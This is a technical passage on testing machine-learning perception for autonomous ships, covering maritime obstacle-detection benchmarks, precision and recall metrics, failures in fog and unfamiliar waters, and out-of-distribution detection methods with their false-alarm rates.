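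The rules differ on how quickly assurance can keep up with changes to a learned component. If developers retrain a detector twice a year, they can repeat a large set of recorded tests each time, so DNV's continuous process is feasible. If a policy adjusts its weights after every voyage, somebody would have to show each time that it still makes the ship give way to vessels on its starboard side. Neither the Code nor the Bureau Veritas note describes a test that could show this in the time a ship spends in port.

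## Perception networks tested on recorded data

To measure how often a camera network misses boats, developers usually start with recorded images, because people can label the boats beforehand and every new version of the network can run on the same set. On LaRS, the most varied public test set for small uncrewed boats, the winner of a 2025 contest found 88% of floating obstacles, counted separately in each image. That figure is useful for comparing networks but is a poor guide to how many boats a ship would miss altogether.

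### From a camera frame to a list of obstacles

An object detector passes the frame through convolutional layers, which turn it into a coarse grid of numbers describing what lies around each position. The network then proposes boxes at each grid position. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of YOLOv7, a widely used detector, in which each proposal consists of the box's centre, width and height, a score for whether it contains any object, a score for each class, and an estimated distance. The software discards low-scoring proposals and, where several boxes cover the same object, keeps only the highest-scoring one.

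A detector of this kind can report only the classes it was trained on, so it has no output for a pier, a floating fence or a tree trunk unless those classes include them.

Segmentation starts from the water instead. WaSR, the standard maritime example, dates from 2020 and newer networks have overtaken it, but its steps are easy to follow. Bovcon and Kristan (2020), in *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles*, built it as follows:

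1. The software shrinks the frame to 512 by 384 pixels.
2. An encoder, a deep stack of convolutional layers, computes features, which are numbers describing the texture and shape around each point.
3. A decoder combines the features with a mask of everything below the horizon, which the software works out from the boat's motion sensor. It then labels every pixel as water, sky or obstacle.
4. The software takes the largest connected patch of water as the surface on which the boat can move. The patch ends where the shore, a pier or another fixed obstacle begins.
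5. Each island of obstacle pixels inside the patch goes on the list of obstacles.

The hard part is that water can look like almost anything. Bovcon and Kristan therefore added a term to the loss function that pulls the features of all water pixels together and pushes those of obstacles away:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ws}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{s_c}{d_c}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of features. For feature $c$, $s_c$ is the mean squared distance of the water pixels from their average, and $d_c$ is the mean squared distance of the obstacle pixels from the water average. The term is small when the water pixels form a tight cluster and the obstacle pixels lie far from it. In a test with 6,317 labelled obstacles, WaSR missed 151, and a version trained without the term missed 2,168.

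This design also lets segmentation flag objects it cannot classify. The training labels put boats, buoys, swans and debris into a single category, so the network only has to recognise that a patch is neither water nor sky. The raft of oil drums from the previous section therefore needs no class of its own. Žust and Kristan (2022), in *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, liken the task to detecting anomalies. The network still has to learn this distinction, however, and may mistake a low, dark, wet object for water or a strong reflection for an obstacle.

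Most of the leading networks are now transformers, which relate distant parts of the image to one another. Many propose whole regions and then classify each one, whereas WaSR classifies each pixel individually. Their encoders have already learned general visual features from very large image collections, so the few thousand labelled pictures of boats are used only to adapt them. Some perform panoptic segmentation, which labels the background and also outlines and classifies each object.

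### Precision, recall and overlap

Suppose a test contains 100 obstacles, and a network finds 90 of them but also raises 30 false alarms. Precision is the share of its detections that are real, which is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of the real obstacles that it finds, 90 out of 100, or 90%. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times 0.75\times 0.90}{0.75+0.90}\approx 0.82.$$

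F1 gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, which is convenient for ranking networks but wrong for most ships. The complete WaSR network had 151 misses and 679 false alarms, for an F1 of 93.7%. Without the motion sensor, it had 374 misses and 296 false alarms, and its F1 rose to 94.7%. But the version without the sensor would be more dangerous on a crewless ship with no other means of seeing small craft, because it misses more than twice as many obstacles.

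Whether a detection counts as a hit usually depends on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Many tests require at least 0.5, which is much harder to reach for small objects. In one set of thermal images, the median buoy or other navigational object measures 8.3 by 18.6 pixels. A box of the right size but 3 pixels to one side has an IoU of 5.3/11.3, or 0.47, so it counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The same error on a ship 200 pixels long gives an IoU of 0.97. Average precision (AP) summarises precision over all confidence thresholds, and its strict form also averages over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95.

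IoU can also be calculated from pixels and averaged over water, sky and obstacles, but large areas then outweigh small ones. *LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023) compared 19 segmentation networks. The best, KNet, had an average pixel IoU of 97.2% but found only 80.4% of the obstacles. F1 has the opposite weakness, because a network that labelled the entire image as obstacle would "find" every boat while producing a single, very large false alarm per image. The MaCVi organisers therefore rank segmentation networks by the product of F1 and average pixel IoU.

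### MODS, LaRS and the MaCVi contests

Researchers at the University of Ljubljana produced both of the main public benchmarks, and the yearly MaCVi workshop has used them for its contests.

| | MODS (2021) | LaRS (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 80,828, in 94 sequences | 4,006 separate frames, each with the nine before it |
| Where from | One small boat on the Slovenian coast | Own recordings, online videos and older datasets, from lakes, rivers and seas |
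| Labels | One frame per second: boxes around 63,579 objects, and lines where fixed obstacles meet the water | Outlines of every obstacle, in eight classes, and 19 attributes of the scene |
| An obstacle counts as found if | Obstacle pixels cover about half of it | Obstacle pixels cover more than 70% of it |

For *MODS* (2021), Bovcon, Muhovič and colleagues had a pilot steer the boat by hand, sometimes straight at an obstacle. They scored fixed obstacles only along the waterline, because an error at the foot of a pier can lead to a collision while one at the top does no harm. They also reported separate results for a "danger zone" within 15 metres of the boat.

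WaSR came first, with a precision of 95.6%, a recall of 87.5% and an F1 of 91.4%. Žust and Kristan later raised WaSR's F1 to 94.9% by training it on only boxes and waterlines, which take about one minute per image to draw, compared with 20 for the original labels. Object detectors did far worse over the whole image. The best of four, Mask R-CNN, reached an F1 of only 17.8% even when Bovcon and colleagues ignored its classification errors, mainly because it missed small, distant objects. It reached 57.6% under the scoring rules for segmentation, so the rules and the training data probably explain part of the gap.

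LaRS is harder. Žust and colleagues searched for crowded, dark, rainy and reflective scenes, and added frames on which an earlier network had failed. Even after retraining on LaRS images, WaSR had an F1 of 61.6%. Some of the drop from 91.4% may come from the stricter rule for counting an obstacle as found, and much of the rest from the more difficult images. Readers can conclude little from a published F1 unless they know which test produced it.

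The first MaCVi contest used MODS (*1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023*, 2022), and later rounds switched to LaRS. The table lists the winners of the surface-obstacle tracks in 2025 and in the round reported in April 2026 (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*).

| Track | Year | Winner | Result | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
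| Segmentation, any hardware | 2025 | WaterFormer | Precision 81.6%, recall 88.0%, F1 84.7% | 1.7 |
| Segmentation, small device | 2025 | RSOS-Net | Precision 66.4%, recall 67.9%, F1 67.1% | 85.1 |
| Segmentation, small device | 2026 | DSOS-Net | Precision 62.6%, recall 69.7%, F1 66.0% | 66.5 |
| Panoptic segmentation | 2025 | MaskDINO | Panoptic quality 53.9% | 1.0 |
| Panoptic segmentation | 2026 | M2F-DINOv3 | Panoptic quality 53.5% | Not given |
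| Thermal detection | 2026 | Six-network ensemble | Average precision 48.7% | About 0.01 |

For every 100 obstacles, WaterFormer missed 12 and raised about 20 false alarms, while DSOS-Net missed 30 and raised about 42. Most of that difference comes from the hardware limits in DSOS-Net's small-device track, where a network must process at least 30 frames per second on a low-power computer, with an input of only 768 by 384 pixels. *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023) had already attributed the weakness of such networks mainly to the low resolution, which makes them miss small obstacles.

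A two-metre survey boat has to accept that trade-off, but a ship does not, because it has the space and electricity for the powerful desktop graphics card that WaterFormer needs. WaterFormer processes 1.7 frames per second, and two vessels closing at 15 knots approach each other by only 4.5 metres between frames. If a developer installs a smaller network instead, the desktop network's F1 scores do not apply to it.

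Panoptic quality is stricter than F1. For each class it is

$$\mathrm{PQ}=\frac{\sum_{\text{hits}}\mathrm{IoU}}{\text{hits}+\tfrac12\,\text{false alarms}+\tfrac12\,\text{misses}},$$

which equals F1 multiplied by the average overlap of the objects found. The contest score is the average over 11 classes, so a rare class such as paddle boards weighs as much as boats. The 2026 winner scored 95.8% on water, sky and fixed obstacles but 37.7% on the eight classes of floating ones.

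Some of that loss hardly matters for avoiding a collision. In their 2023 tests, Žust and colleagues found that the best panoptic network scored 21.8% on floating obstacles, and 33.6% when they ignored whether it had assigned the right class. It often labelled rowing boats and paddle boards as ordinary boats, which a planner can still steer around, and it merged neighbouring objects into one. But it also labelled swimmers' pixels as water, and a planner cannot steer around a swimmer the network has missed.

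Scores barely changed between the two rounds. The organisers' own network, PanSR, scored 57.3% in both years, and no entrant beat it. Different teams enter each year, so this is weak evidence that the methods have stalled. The organisers did not repeat the any-hardware segmentation track in 2026. The fifth round, reported in November in *5th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Nallaguntla and colleagues, 2026), covers sonar, underwater images and a boat's own motion. WaterFormer's result therefore dates from submissions that closed in December 2024, and current models may well do better.

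### Size, distance and scene

Small objects account for most of the misses. In MODS, WaSR detected 73.1% of obstacles with an area under 255 pixels, and at least 95.9% in every larger size class. RefineNet, a general-purpose network, detected 84.1% of these smallest obstacles, but with more false alarms. The pattern is the same in LaRS, where the smallest obstacles are also the most numerous.

Obstacles that look small in a ship's camera image are usually far away. The small boat in the earlier example is half a nautical mile off and two minutes from collision. If it is 5 metres long and broadside on, and the camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels, the boat is about 9 pixels wide. Shrinking the image to the 768-pixel width used in the small-device contest leaves the boat fewer than 4 pixels wide. Bovcon and Kristan excluded anything smaller than 5 by 5 pixels from their WaSR scores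 because they judged that it posed no threat to their boat at that resolution. That was reasonable for a boat that can stop in a few metres, but a ship may have its last chance to turn in time while the obstacle is still that small in the image. A narrower lens or a sharper sensor would make the boat span more pixels, but the lens would reduce the field of view and the sensor would require more computing.

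The danger-zone results have the same limitation. All four detectors in MODS reached an F1 of 93% or more within 15 metres. That zone suits a boat moving at 1.5 metres per second, which takes ten seconds to cross it, but at a closing speed of 15 knots a vessel would reach an obstacle 15 metres away in about two seconds.

Networks can also learn to estimate distance. In the 2025 contest on finding buoys and estimating their range, the two best entries had an average relative error of about 15%, with more weight given to confident detections. At half a nautical mile, 15% is roughly 140 metres, or 18 seconds at 15 knots. That would be accurate enough for a first warning, but radar measures range far more accurately.

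WaSR detected 97% of the vessels in MODS, 91% of the people and 78% of everything else. The result for people is less reassuring than the one for vessels because it is lower and based on few examples. People make up only 0.7% of the labels, around 440 boxes, and the number of different people is presumably much smaller, since the labels come once per second and the same person can be labelled repeatedly.

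In the first LaRS tests, scores fell sharply at night and in scenes with strong reflections, rain, dirty lenses or floating plants, but fog was among the easier conditions. Night, rain and fog each make up less than 5% of the dataset, so the score for each probably rests on a few dozen test images. The 2026 entries built on large pre-trained encoders did better than PanSR at night and in heavy reflections, which suggests that broad pre-training helps where maritime images are scarce. The next section covers accuracy in conditions that are missing from the training data altogether.

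### Thermal cameras, fusion and prediction

Thermal cameras work in the dark but make the problem of small objects worse. The 2026 thermal contest used 1,258 images from German, British and Dutch waters, 381 of them for testing, and 63.4% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The winning ensemble had an average precision of 82.7% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but 47.1% at 0.75, so it usually found the object but often drew an imprecise box. It took two to three minutes per image on a data-centre processor, so the small boat in the example would have hit the ship before the ensemble had processed one image. The third-placed entry scored 1.8 points lower and ran about 150 times faster.

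Label quality also affected that entry's score. The entry's developers, at HD Korea Shipbuilding, noticed that the annotators had labelled wind turbines inconsistently. Correcting the training labels raised the score by 2.7 points, more than the gap between first and third place.

Adding sensors does not by itself provide redundancy when one network processes the data from all of them. In another 2026 contest, networks received colour, thermal and lidar data together and had to label water, sky, and fixed and moving obstacles. The winner's IoU on moving obstacles fell from 78.8% by day to 35.4% at night, and the runner-up's fell from 70.3% to 7.4%. Thermal cameras and lidar do not need daylight, so their data probably still showed many of those obstacles, but the networks had learned to depend on the colour image. The winning team had modelled poor visibility, which is the most likely reason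 its score fell less. A developer who claims redundancy should report the score with each sensor switched off in turn.

Networks can also combine camera images with the electronic chart. Entrants in a further 2026 track had to find buoys in an image and match each to its chart symbol. The winning entry found 69.3% of the visible buoys, and 92.5% of the matches it reported were correct. The best methods owed much of their success to geometry, because they first calculated where a charted buoy should appear in the image and then searched there. That approach would not work for objects missing from the chart, such as a drifting boat.

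None of the MaCVi rounds from 2025 onwards included a radar track, so they provide no scores for learned radar detection to compare with those for cameras. This gap matters because radar is the sensor ships depend on most in fog.

Tests of ship-track prediction from AIS data need no manual labelling, because the later part of each record shows where the ship went. Nguyen and Fablet's TrAISformer (2021), a transformer network trained on AIS records, forecast positions up to about ten hours ahead with an average error below 10 nautical miles. That is useful for traffic planning or for noticing that a ship has left its usual route, but collision avoidance requires errors to stay within a few hundred metres over some minutes.

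A learned predictor of ship movements over several minutes needs to outperform a straight-line forecast. If the 9-knot target in the worked encounter turns by 30 degrees, a straight-line forecast is about 0.4 nautical miles wrong five minutes later. But most ships hold their course most of the time, so an average over all tracks mainly measures performance on these easy cases and gives little weight to turns, which are the reason for using a learned predictor.

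This effect also appeared in the fifth MaCVi round, in the related task of estimating a boat's own path from its video. Of the 92 development clips, 54 were nearly straight. On the test clips, a dummy entry that ignored the images and assumed constant velocity had an average drift of 28.0%, compared with 58.0% for the learned system the organisers supplied as a starting point and 9.15% for the winning entry. Without the dummy entry, a mediocre predictor might have looked useful. AIS predictors need the same comparison, with turning ships scored separately.

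### From frames to encounters

A boat met at sea stays in view for minutes, and the system needs to establish a track of it while the ship still has time to turn. Scores pooled over separate frames do not measure the probability that the system will do this, and a naive calculation from them makes that probability look far higher than it is.

A network that misses a boat because it is too small, too dark or too unusual in one frame will probably miss it in the next, since successive frames show the same boat in the same light against the same water. Misses are therefore not independent. If a network misses a boat in one frame out of ten, treating the misses as independent gives a chance of $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, for ten misses in a row, which is probably much too low.

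Let $q$ be the share of frames in which the network misses a particular boat. It varies from boat to boat. Even if the misses for each single boat were independent, the chance of ten in a row for a boat picked at random would be

$$\mathbb{E}\left[q^{10}\right]\;\ge\;\left(\mathbb{E}[q]\right)^{10},$$

and the two sides are equal only if $q$ is the same for every boat. The following three networks all have a frame recall of 90%.

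| How the misses are spread | Chance of missing ten frames in a row |
|---|---|
| Every boat in 10% of frames | 1 in 10 billion |
| Nine boats out of ten in 5% of frames, the tenth in 55% | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Nine boats out of ten never, the tenth always | 1 in 10 |

Recall can also understate how useful a network is for keeping a look-out. A network with a recall of only 70% could support a good look-out if its misses were isolated, because a tracker estimates a boat's position across short gaps in detection.

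Real errors cluster in particular scenes. When Bovcon and colleagues plotted how far each network misplaced the water's edge in MODS, a few of the 94 sequences stood out. In two, the networks labelled a strip of water behind a floating barrier as an obstacle. In three others, all the leading networks failed to mark a large part of a distant, fog-bound shore as an obstacle. These examples concern fixed obstacles, but they show that errors can persist through a scene and that several networks can share them. A second camera network trained on the same images would have been little help in those three foggy sequences.

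Existing labels only partly allow a better measure. In LaRS, only the last of every ten frames has labels, so they can't be used to count how many frames in a row a network missed an obstacle. MODS has labels for every second of its sequences, so a researcher could report the distance at which the network first detected each obstacle and the longest gap in detection afterwards. These two numbers would be more useful to an approver than F1.

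The test images are also less independent of the training images than they appear. The boat that recorded MODS had earlier recorded MaSTr1325, the main training set for segmentation, with the camera about 0.7 metres above the water. Images from MaSTr1325 make up a third of LaRS. Žust and colleagues kept all frames from any one sequence on the same side of the split between training and testing, which prevents near-duplicates, but the same harbour or camera can still appear on both sides. They also balanced scene types and reflection levels between the two sides, which is good practice for comparing networks but overestimates performance on a new route. Tests filmed from this close to the water also overestimate performance for a ship whose cameras will be on the bridge. The video task in the fifth MaCVi round is stricter, because no boat contributes clips to more than one part of the data.

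Contests also bias results, because entrants can adjust their systems to the test. The winner of the 2026 thermal track generated provisional labels for the 381 test images and trained on them, so its score was measured on images to which it had already adapted. In the video task of the fifth round, the top three teams disclosed that they had used the public test leaderboard to choose settings, and Kiefer and colleagues warn that the scores may overstate performance on new data. In the sonar task, the hidden test labels were briefly accessible online. The organisers found no evidence that anyone had used them, but could not rule it out. A developer preparing a safety case faces the same temptation to adjust a system to a private test set, and nobody publishes how often the developer has looked at that set.

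Under the MASS Code, an autonomous ship should be as safe as a conventional one. That comparison needs a human score, but the MODS and LaRS papers and the MaCVi reports do not give the miss rate of an experienced look-out on the same scenes. Even a human score on the still images would be an unfair comparison, because a look-out who watches a speck through binoculars for half a minute has information that no single frame contains.

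The number of encounters is also small. Even if all 94 sequences in MODS were independent encounters and a network detected the obstacle in time in every one, the $3/p$ rule from the previous section would only support a miss rate below about 3%, or one in 31. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 would take about 32 times as many encounters.

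## Conditions and objects missing from the training data

A benchmark score measures a network's accuracy on images similar to its training data. A ship will eventually encounter conditions or objects missing from that data, and then it matters how much accuracy the network loses and whether any software on board can detect the loss. Maritime researchers have measured the loss in a few cases and tested warning methods in fewer. Some of the best figures come from studies of cars or satellite images, and they are only a rough guide to how a network will perform with a ship's camera.

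### Five kinds of departure

| What is new | Case at sea | Where the trouble lies |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Fog, low sun on the water, night, spray on the lens | A familiar boat produces unfamiliar pixels |
| Object | A lost container floating awash, a capsized hull | The training images contain nothing like it |
| Meaning | A diver's flag on a buoy, a vessel on fire | The network may name the object correctly, but the usual manoeuvre is wrong |
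| Region or ship type | A detector trained around one Chinese port and used on a European canal | Hulls, shorelines, light and traffic all differ |
| Sensor data | A false AIS position, a noisy rudder sensor | The scene is ordinary but the input describes it wrongly |

Fog is the easiest of these to put into equations. Liu and colleagues give the standard model of a hazy image,

$$g(x)=f(x)\,t(x)+A\,\bigl(1-t(x)\bigr),$$

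where $f$ is the clear image, $A$ the brightness of the haze and $t$ the share of light from the object that reaches the camera. In even fog, $t=e^{-\beta d}$ at distance $d$. If visibility $V$ means the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, then $\beta\approx 3/V$. The small boat half a nautical mile away keeps 47% of its contrast when visibility is 2 nautical miles, 6% when it is 1,000 metres and 0.4% when it is 500 metres. *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026) classes visibility between 500 and 1,000 metres as only "light haze", with restricted navigation, so a ship may still be under way when its camera has almost nothing to work with.

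Developers also use such formulas to make training images. They darken a clear picture to imitate night, add streaks for rain, cover parts of it for snow, or combine several of these steps. Liu and colleagues list no formula that reproduces how a drop of salt water on the lens bends and blurs one patch of the view. Generative networks can produce more realistic weather, but most of that work uses road scenes.

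Researchers were concerned about unknown objects before deep networks became dominant in the field. *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles* (Kristan, Sulić Kenk and colleagues, 2015) listed floating wood and scuba divers among the obstacles a small boat must detect. Segmentation can flag such objects without identifying what they are, but a container that barely breaks the surface may still look like a wave.

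A familiar object with a new meaning causes a different kind of error. Suppose a network labels a buoy with a diver's flag as "buoy". The label is correct and would raise the network's benchmark score, but a planner that passes 10 metres from the buoy may run over a diver. Falsified data can also cause errors while the camera network works as tested. Liu and colleagues note that vessels can switch AIS off and that false signals occur. The fault may then enter only when the system combines the camera's detections with other sources.

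### How much accuracy networks lose

*WUTDet* (2026) contains 100,576 images with 381,378 labelled ships and can be used to compare detection accuracy across weather conditions. Most of the images come from a camera on a 35-metre supply vessel that spent three months in the waters around Zhoushan, China. The table gives the best of 20 detectors' scores on the strict form of average precision.

| Condition | Images | Labelled ships per image | Average precision |
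|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14,688 | 4.0 | 71.9% |
| Fog | 3,380 | 2.9 | 72.9% |
| Low light | 578 | 4.0 | 72.9% |
| Glare | 900 | 3.3 | 70.7% |
| Rain | 694 | 3.1 | 65.5% |

All 20 detectors scored higher in fog than in normal conditions, but this is weak evidence that they detect ships reliably in fog. The training images included all five conditions, so the comparison only covers conditions the detectors were trained on. The labels also depend on what the annotators could see. The dataset's makers removed frames with no visible ship and frames with severe blur. A ship completely hidden by fog has no label, so missing it doesn't lower a detector's score. Foggy images have fewer labelled ships on average, which fits this explanation, though there may simply have been fewer ships around in fog.

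Changing the dataset lowered detection scores far more. The same study built a mixed test set, Ship-GEN, from 3,276 images in WUTDet, WaterScenes and WSODD. The best detector, trained on WUTDet, scored 71.8% on its own test set but 46.3% on the mixed one. Its score for large ships, which should be easy to detect, fell from 88.4% to 49.6%. Detectors trained on the other two collections did even worse. For ships under 32 by 32 pixels, the same model scored 5.4% after training on WSODD and 10.0% after training on WaterScenes.

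These drops reflect differences in labelling as well as a weaker ability to find ships, because this form of average precision rewards tight boxes and people who label different collections draw boxes differently. On the other hand, some of the Ship-GEN images come from WUTDet, so a detector trained on WUTDet would probably lose more in wholly new waters than its result shows. Either way, a developer cannot assume that a score from one port will hold at another. The water can also look different from the training data. *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* reports that the winning segmentation networks coped well with night scenes, but it lists unfamiliar reflections as an unsolved problem.

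An overall score can hide such a collapse. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained classifiers to tell cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels apart in satellite radar images, and tested them on images from a different satellite. One classifier kept an accuracy of 64.5%, but it labelled 99.8% of the cargo ships correctly and none of the tankers or fishing vessels. Cargo ships made up 64.5% of the test set, so a program that labelled every ship as cargo would have scored the same. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 33.3%, which is what guessing would give. Satellite radar has little in common with a camera on a bridge, but the overall score on a maritime test set made up mostly of tankers could likewise hide the fact that a system missed every kayak.

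None of these experiments involved training a network in clear weather and then testing it in fog. The clearest figures for that comparison come from road scenes. In *Adversarial Attacked Teacher for Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2024), a detector trained on clear street scenes had a mean average precision of 18.4% on the same kind of scenes with synthetic fog, against 43.5% for one trained on foggy images. One existing method closed most of the gap, reaching 41.7%, by also training on unlabelled foggy images. A shipowner could collect unlabelled images of fog cheaply, but could not collect as many images of capsized hulls.

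Bad weather affects radar far less than it affects cameras, but a network that interprets radar data can still perform poorly in weather missing from its training data. *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024) compared car-radar networks trained only in normal weather with networks trained on an equal amount of data from seven weather conditions. Those trained only in normal weather did clearly worse in rain, sleet, snow and fog, and failed to detect buses and trucks in heavy snow and sleet. Two different network designs lost accuracy in the same conditions, so the training data were a more likely cause than the design. The specific results do not carry over to marine radar, which works at longer range and against sea clutter, but developers still should not assume that a learned radar component is as robust to weather as the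 radar itself.

### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A classifier computes a raw score $a_k$ for each class it knows and converts the scores into numbers that look like probabilities, using the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

Softmax converts a classifier's raw scores into probabilities that always add up to 1 over the known classes, which do not include "none of these". Suppose the classes are ship, buoy and kayak, and a capsized hull produces raw scores of 4, 0 and −1. Softmax gives "ship" a probability of 97.6%. An ordinary ship with scores of 6, 2 and 1 also gets 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The conversion therefore loses the information that the ordinary ship matched its class more strongly.

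Even after training, a network can assign high confidence to inputs unlike any in its training data. Training moves the boundaries between classes until the training images fall on the right sides, but those boundaries also divide regions that contain no training images. An unfamiliar input can be far from every training image and still get high confidence because it is also far from every boundary. Calibration, which adjusts confidence so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, helps on familiar data but gives no assurance on unfamiliar data.

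An object detector assigns confidence scores only to the boxes it draws, so a container it misses has no score to check. To detect such an object, a monitor has to examine the whole image or every pixel in it.

### Five ways to score unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution detector assigns each input a number and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold. In the formulas below, $z$ is the list of features the network computes for an input, $\mu_c$ is the average of those features over the training examples of class $c$, and $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ is entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many classes.

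| Method | Score | The score is high when |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | $1-\max_k p_k$ | no class has a clear lead |
| Energy | $-\log\sum_k e^{a_k}$ | all the raw scores are low |
| Feature distance | $\min_c\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert$ | the input lies far from the average of every known class |
| Reconstruction error | $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ | a second network cannot rebuild the input |
| Ensemble disagreement | $H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p^{(m)})$ | several networks are sure of different answers |

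The energy score reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. In the example, the score is −6.0 for the ordinary ship and −4.0 for the capsized hull, so a threshold between these values would separate them.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input $x$ into a short summary and then rebuilds it as $\hat x$. If it was trained only on normal data, it should rebuild abnormal data badly. An ensemble consists of $M$ separately trained networks, and $\bar p$ is the average of their outputs. In an ensemble of two, if one network assigns all its probability to "ship" and the other assigns all of it to "buoy", the disagreement score is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If both split their probability equally between the two classes, the score is zero. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by running one network several times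 with randomly chosen units switched off.

All five can fail. An unfamiliar hull that resembles a known class will have high raw scores and familiar features, and networks trained on the same images can all give the same wrong answer.

### How the methods have performed

A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unknown input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known one. Random scores would give 50%. Awais and colleagues left one ship class at a time out of training and tested whether the scores could distinguish it from the known classes. The table gives each method's best result among six pre-trained networks. This overstates how well the methods would perform in practice, because a developer would have to choose the network before encountering the unknown ship.

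| Class left out | Satellite dataset | Softmax | Dropout variance | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | FUSARShip | 62.9% | 51.7% | 59.6% |
| Fishing | FUSARShip | 42.1% | 49.0% | 66.3% |
| Tanker | FUSARShip | 42.5% | 50.2% | 87.9% |
| Cargo | OpenSARShip | 45.8% | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Fishing | OpenSARShip | 75.0% | 52.0% | 82.9% |
| Tanker | OpenSARShip | 58.4% | 51.5% | 48.0% |

Feature distance did best overall, but its result for tankers was 87.9% on one dataset and worse than chance on the other. A good result for one unknown class is weak evidence of how well a method will detect another. Dropout variance was no better than guessing, partly because the researchers applied dropout only to a small final stage on top of a fixed network. The distance scores were also poor at finding ordinary mistakes among known classes, so a ship that relied on them would need a separate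 check for such mistakes.

Little work on this problem uses images taken from ships. In *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021) noted how little had been done in the maritime domain. The most relevant study since then is *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023), which concerns the GreenHopper, a Danish ferry designed to cross the Limfjord autonomously. The study's classifier sorts image crops into seven classes, including red buoys, kayaks and sailboats with the sail up or down, and the baseline network was right 97.6% of the time on known classes.

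Becktor and colleagues had no examples of unknown objects to train their classifier on, so they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and sampled artificial outliers from its tails. They trained the network to give those samples a different energy from real examples, then averaged over about ten dropout runs. On the ship images, this improved the false-alarm measure FPR95 by 44.2% over the baseline. The test was probably easier than identifying unknown objects at sea, because the six outlier collections they describe contain textures, house numbers and scenes from places such as rooms, which resemble a boat much less than a capsized hull does.

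They also found that researchers use "FPR95" for two quantities. One is the share of ordinary inputs that set off an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of unknown ones. The other is the share of unknown inputs that go undetected when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones. An approver needs to know which definition applies, because under the second, one ordinary image in 20 sets off a false alarm.

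*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) uses motion data to detect faulty sensors and steering. A recurrent network forecasts the vessel's speed, turning and other motion over the next 60 one-second steps. An autoencoder trained on normal voyages then reconstructs the forecast, and a large reconstruction error marks it as abnormal. The alarm can therefore come before the vessel reaches the abnormal state. The tests covered five simulated vessels, two of them underwater vehicles, with added sensor noise, rudder errors and sudden currents. AUROC reached 99% for several vessels. However, the disturbances were artificial, and an attacker who shifts a position signal slowly enough might avoid detection because the autoencoder accepts the change as normal drift.

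Road research has the largest comparison of methods on camera images. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) collected results on unknown obstacles such as lost cargo. The figures below are the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags as obstacles when it catches 95% of the obstacle pixels.

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | LostAndFound |
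|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| Ensemble | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| PixOOD | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| RbA, with stand-in unknowns in training | 0.08% | 22.6% |

The classic uncertainty scores did badly, and the ensemble did worst. Newer methods designed for segmentation cut false alarms by a factor of 50 or more on one benchmark, but RbA lost most of that advantage on the other. RbA flags regions that don't fit any known class. The version in the table was trained with objects cut out of other image collections, so it may be better at detecting obstacles that resemble those objects. Tarmac is also a much steadier background than water, and no comparable maritime benchmark exists to test whether breaking waves would cause false alarms.

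### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a monitor checks one frame per second and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames. A four-hour watch has 14,400 frames, so it produces about 144 false alarms. Suppose also that one frame in 10,000 shows something truly novel, and that the monitor catches 95% of those. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0094,$$

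or less than 1%. An officer who responds to every alarm will find nothing about 105 times for each real case. To make half the alarms real, the monitor would have to flag only about one ordinary frame in 10,500.

Counting frames rather than objects overstates how often a ship meets something new. A strange object that stays in view for two minutes fills 120 frames, so if one frame in 10,000 shows such an object, the ship meets one every 83 watches, or about two weeks of continuous sailing. In that time the monitor would flag roughly 12,000 ordinary frames.

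A developer can require several flagged frames in a row before the alarm sounds. False alarms cluster, as misses do, because the same glare or odd-looking pier stays in view for minutes. Three in a row will therefore occur more often than about once in a million frames, the rate expected if false alarms were independent. Because of this clustering, the 144 flagged frames may amount to only a handful of separate interruptions, but a rule about consecutive frames will not remove the longest ones. The useful figure is the number of separate false alarms per watch, measured on the ship's own route.

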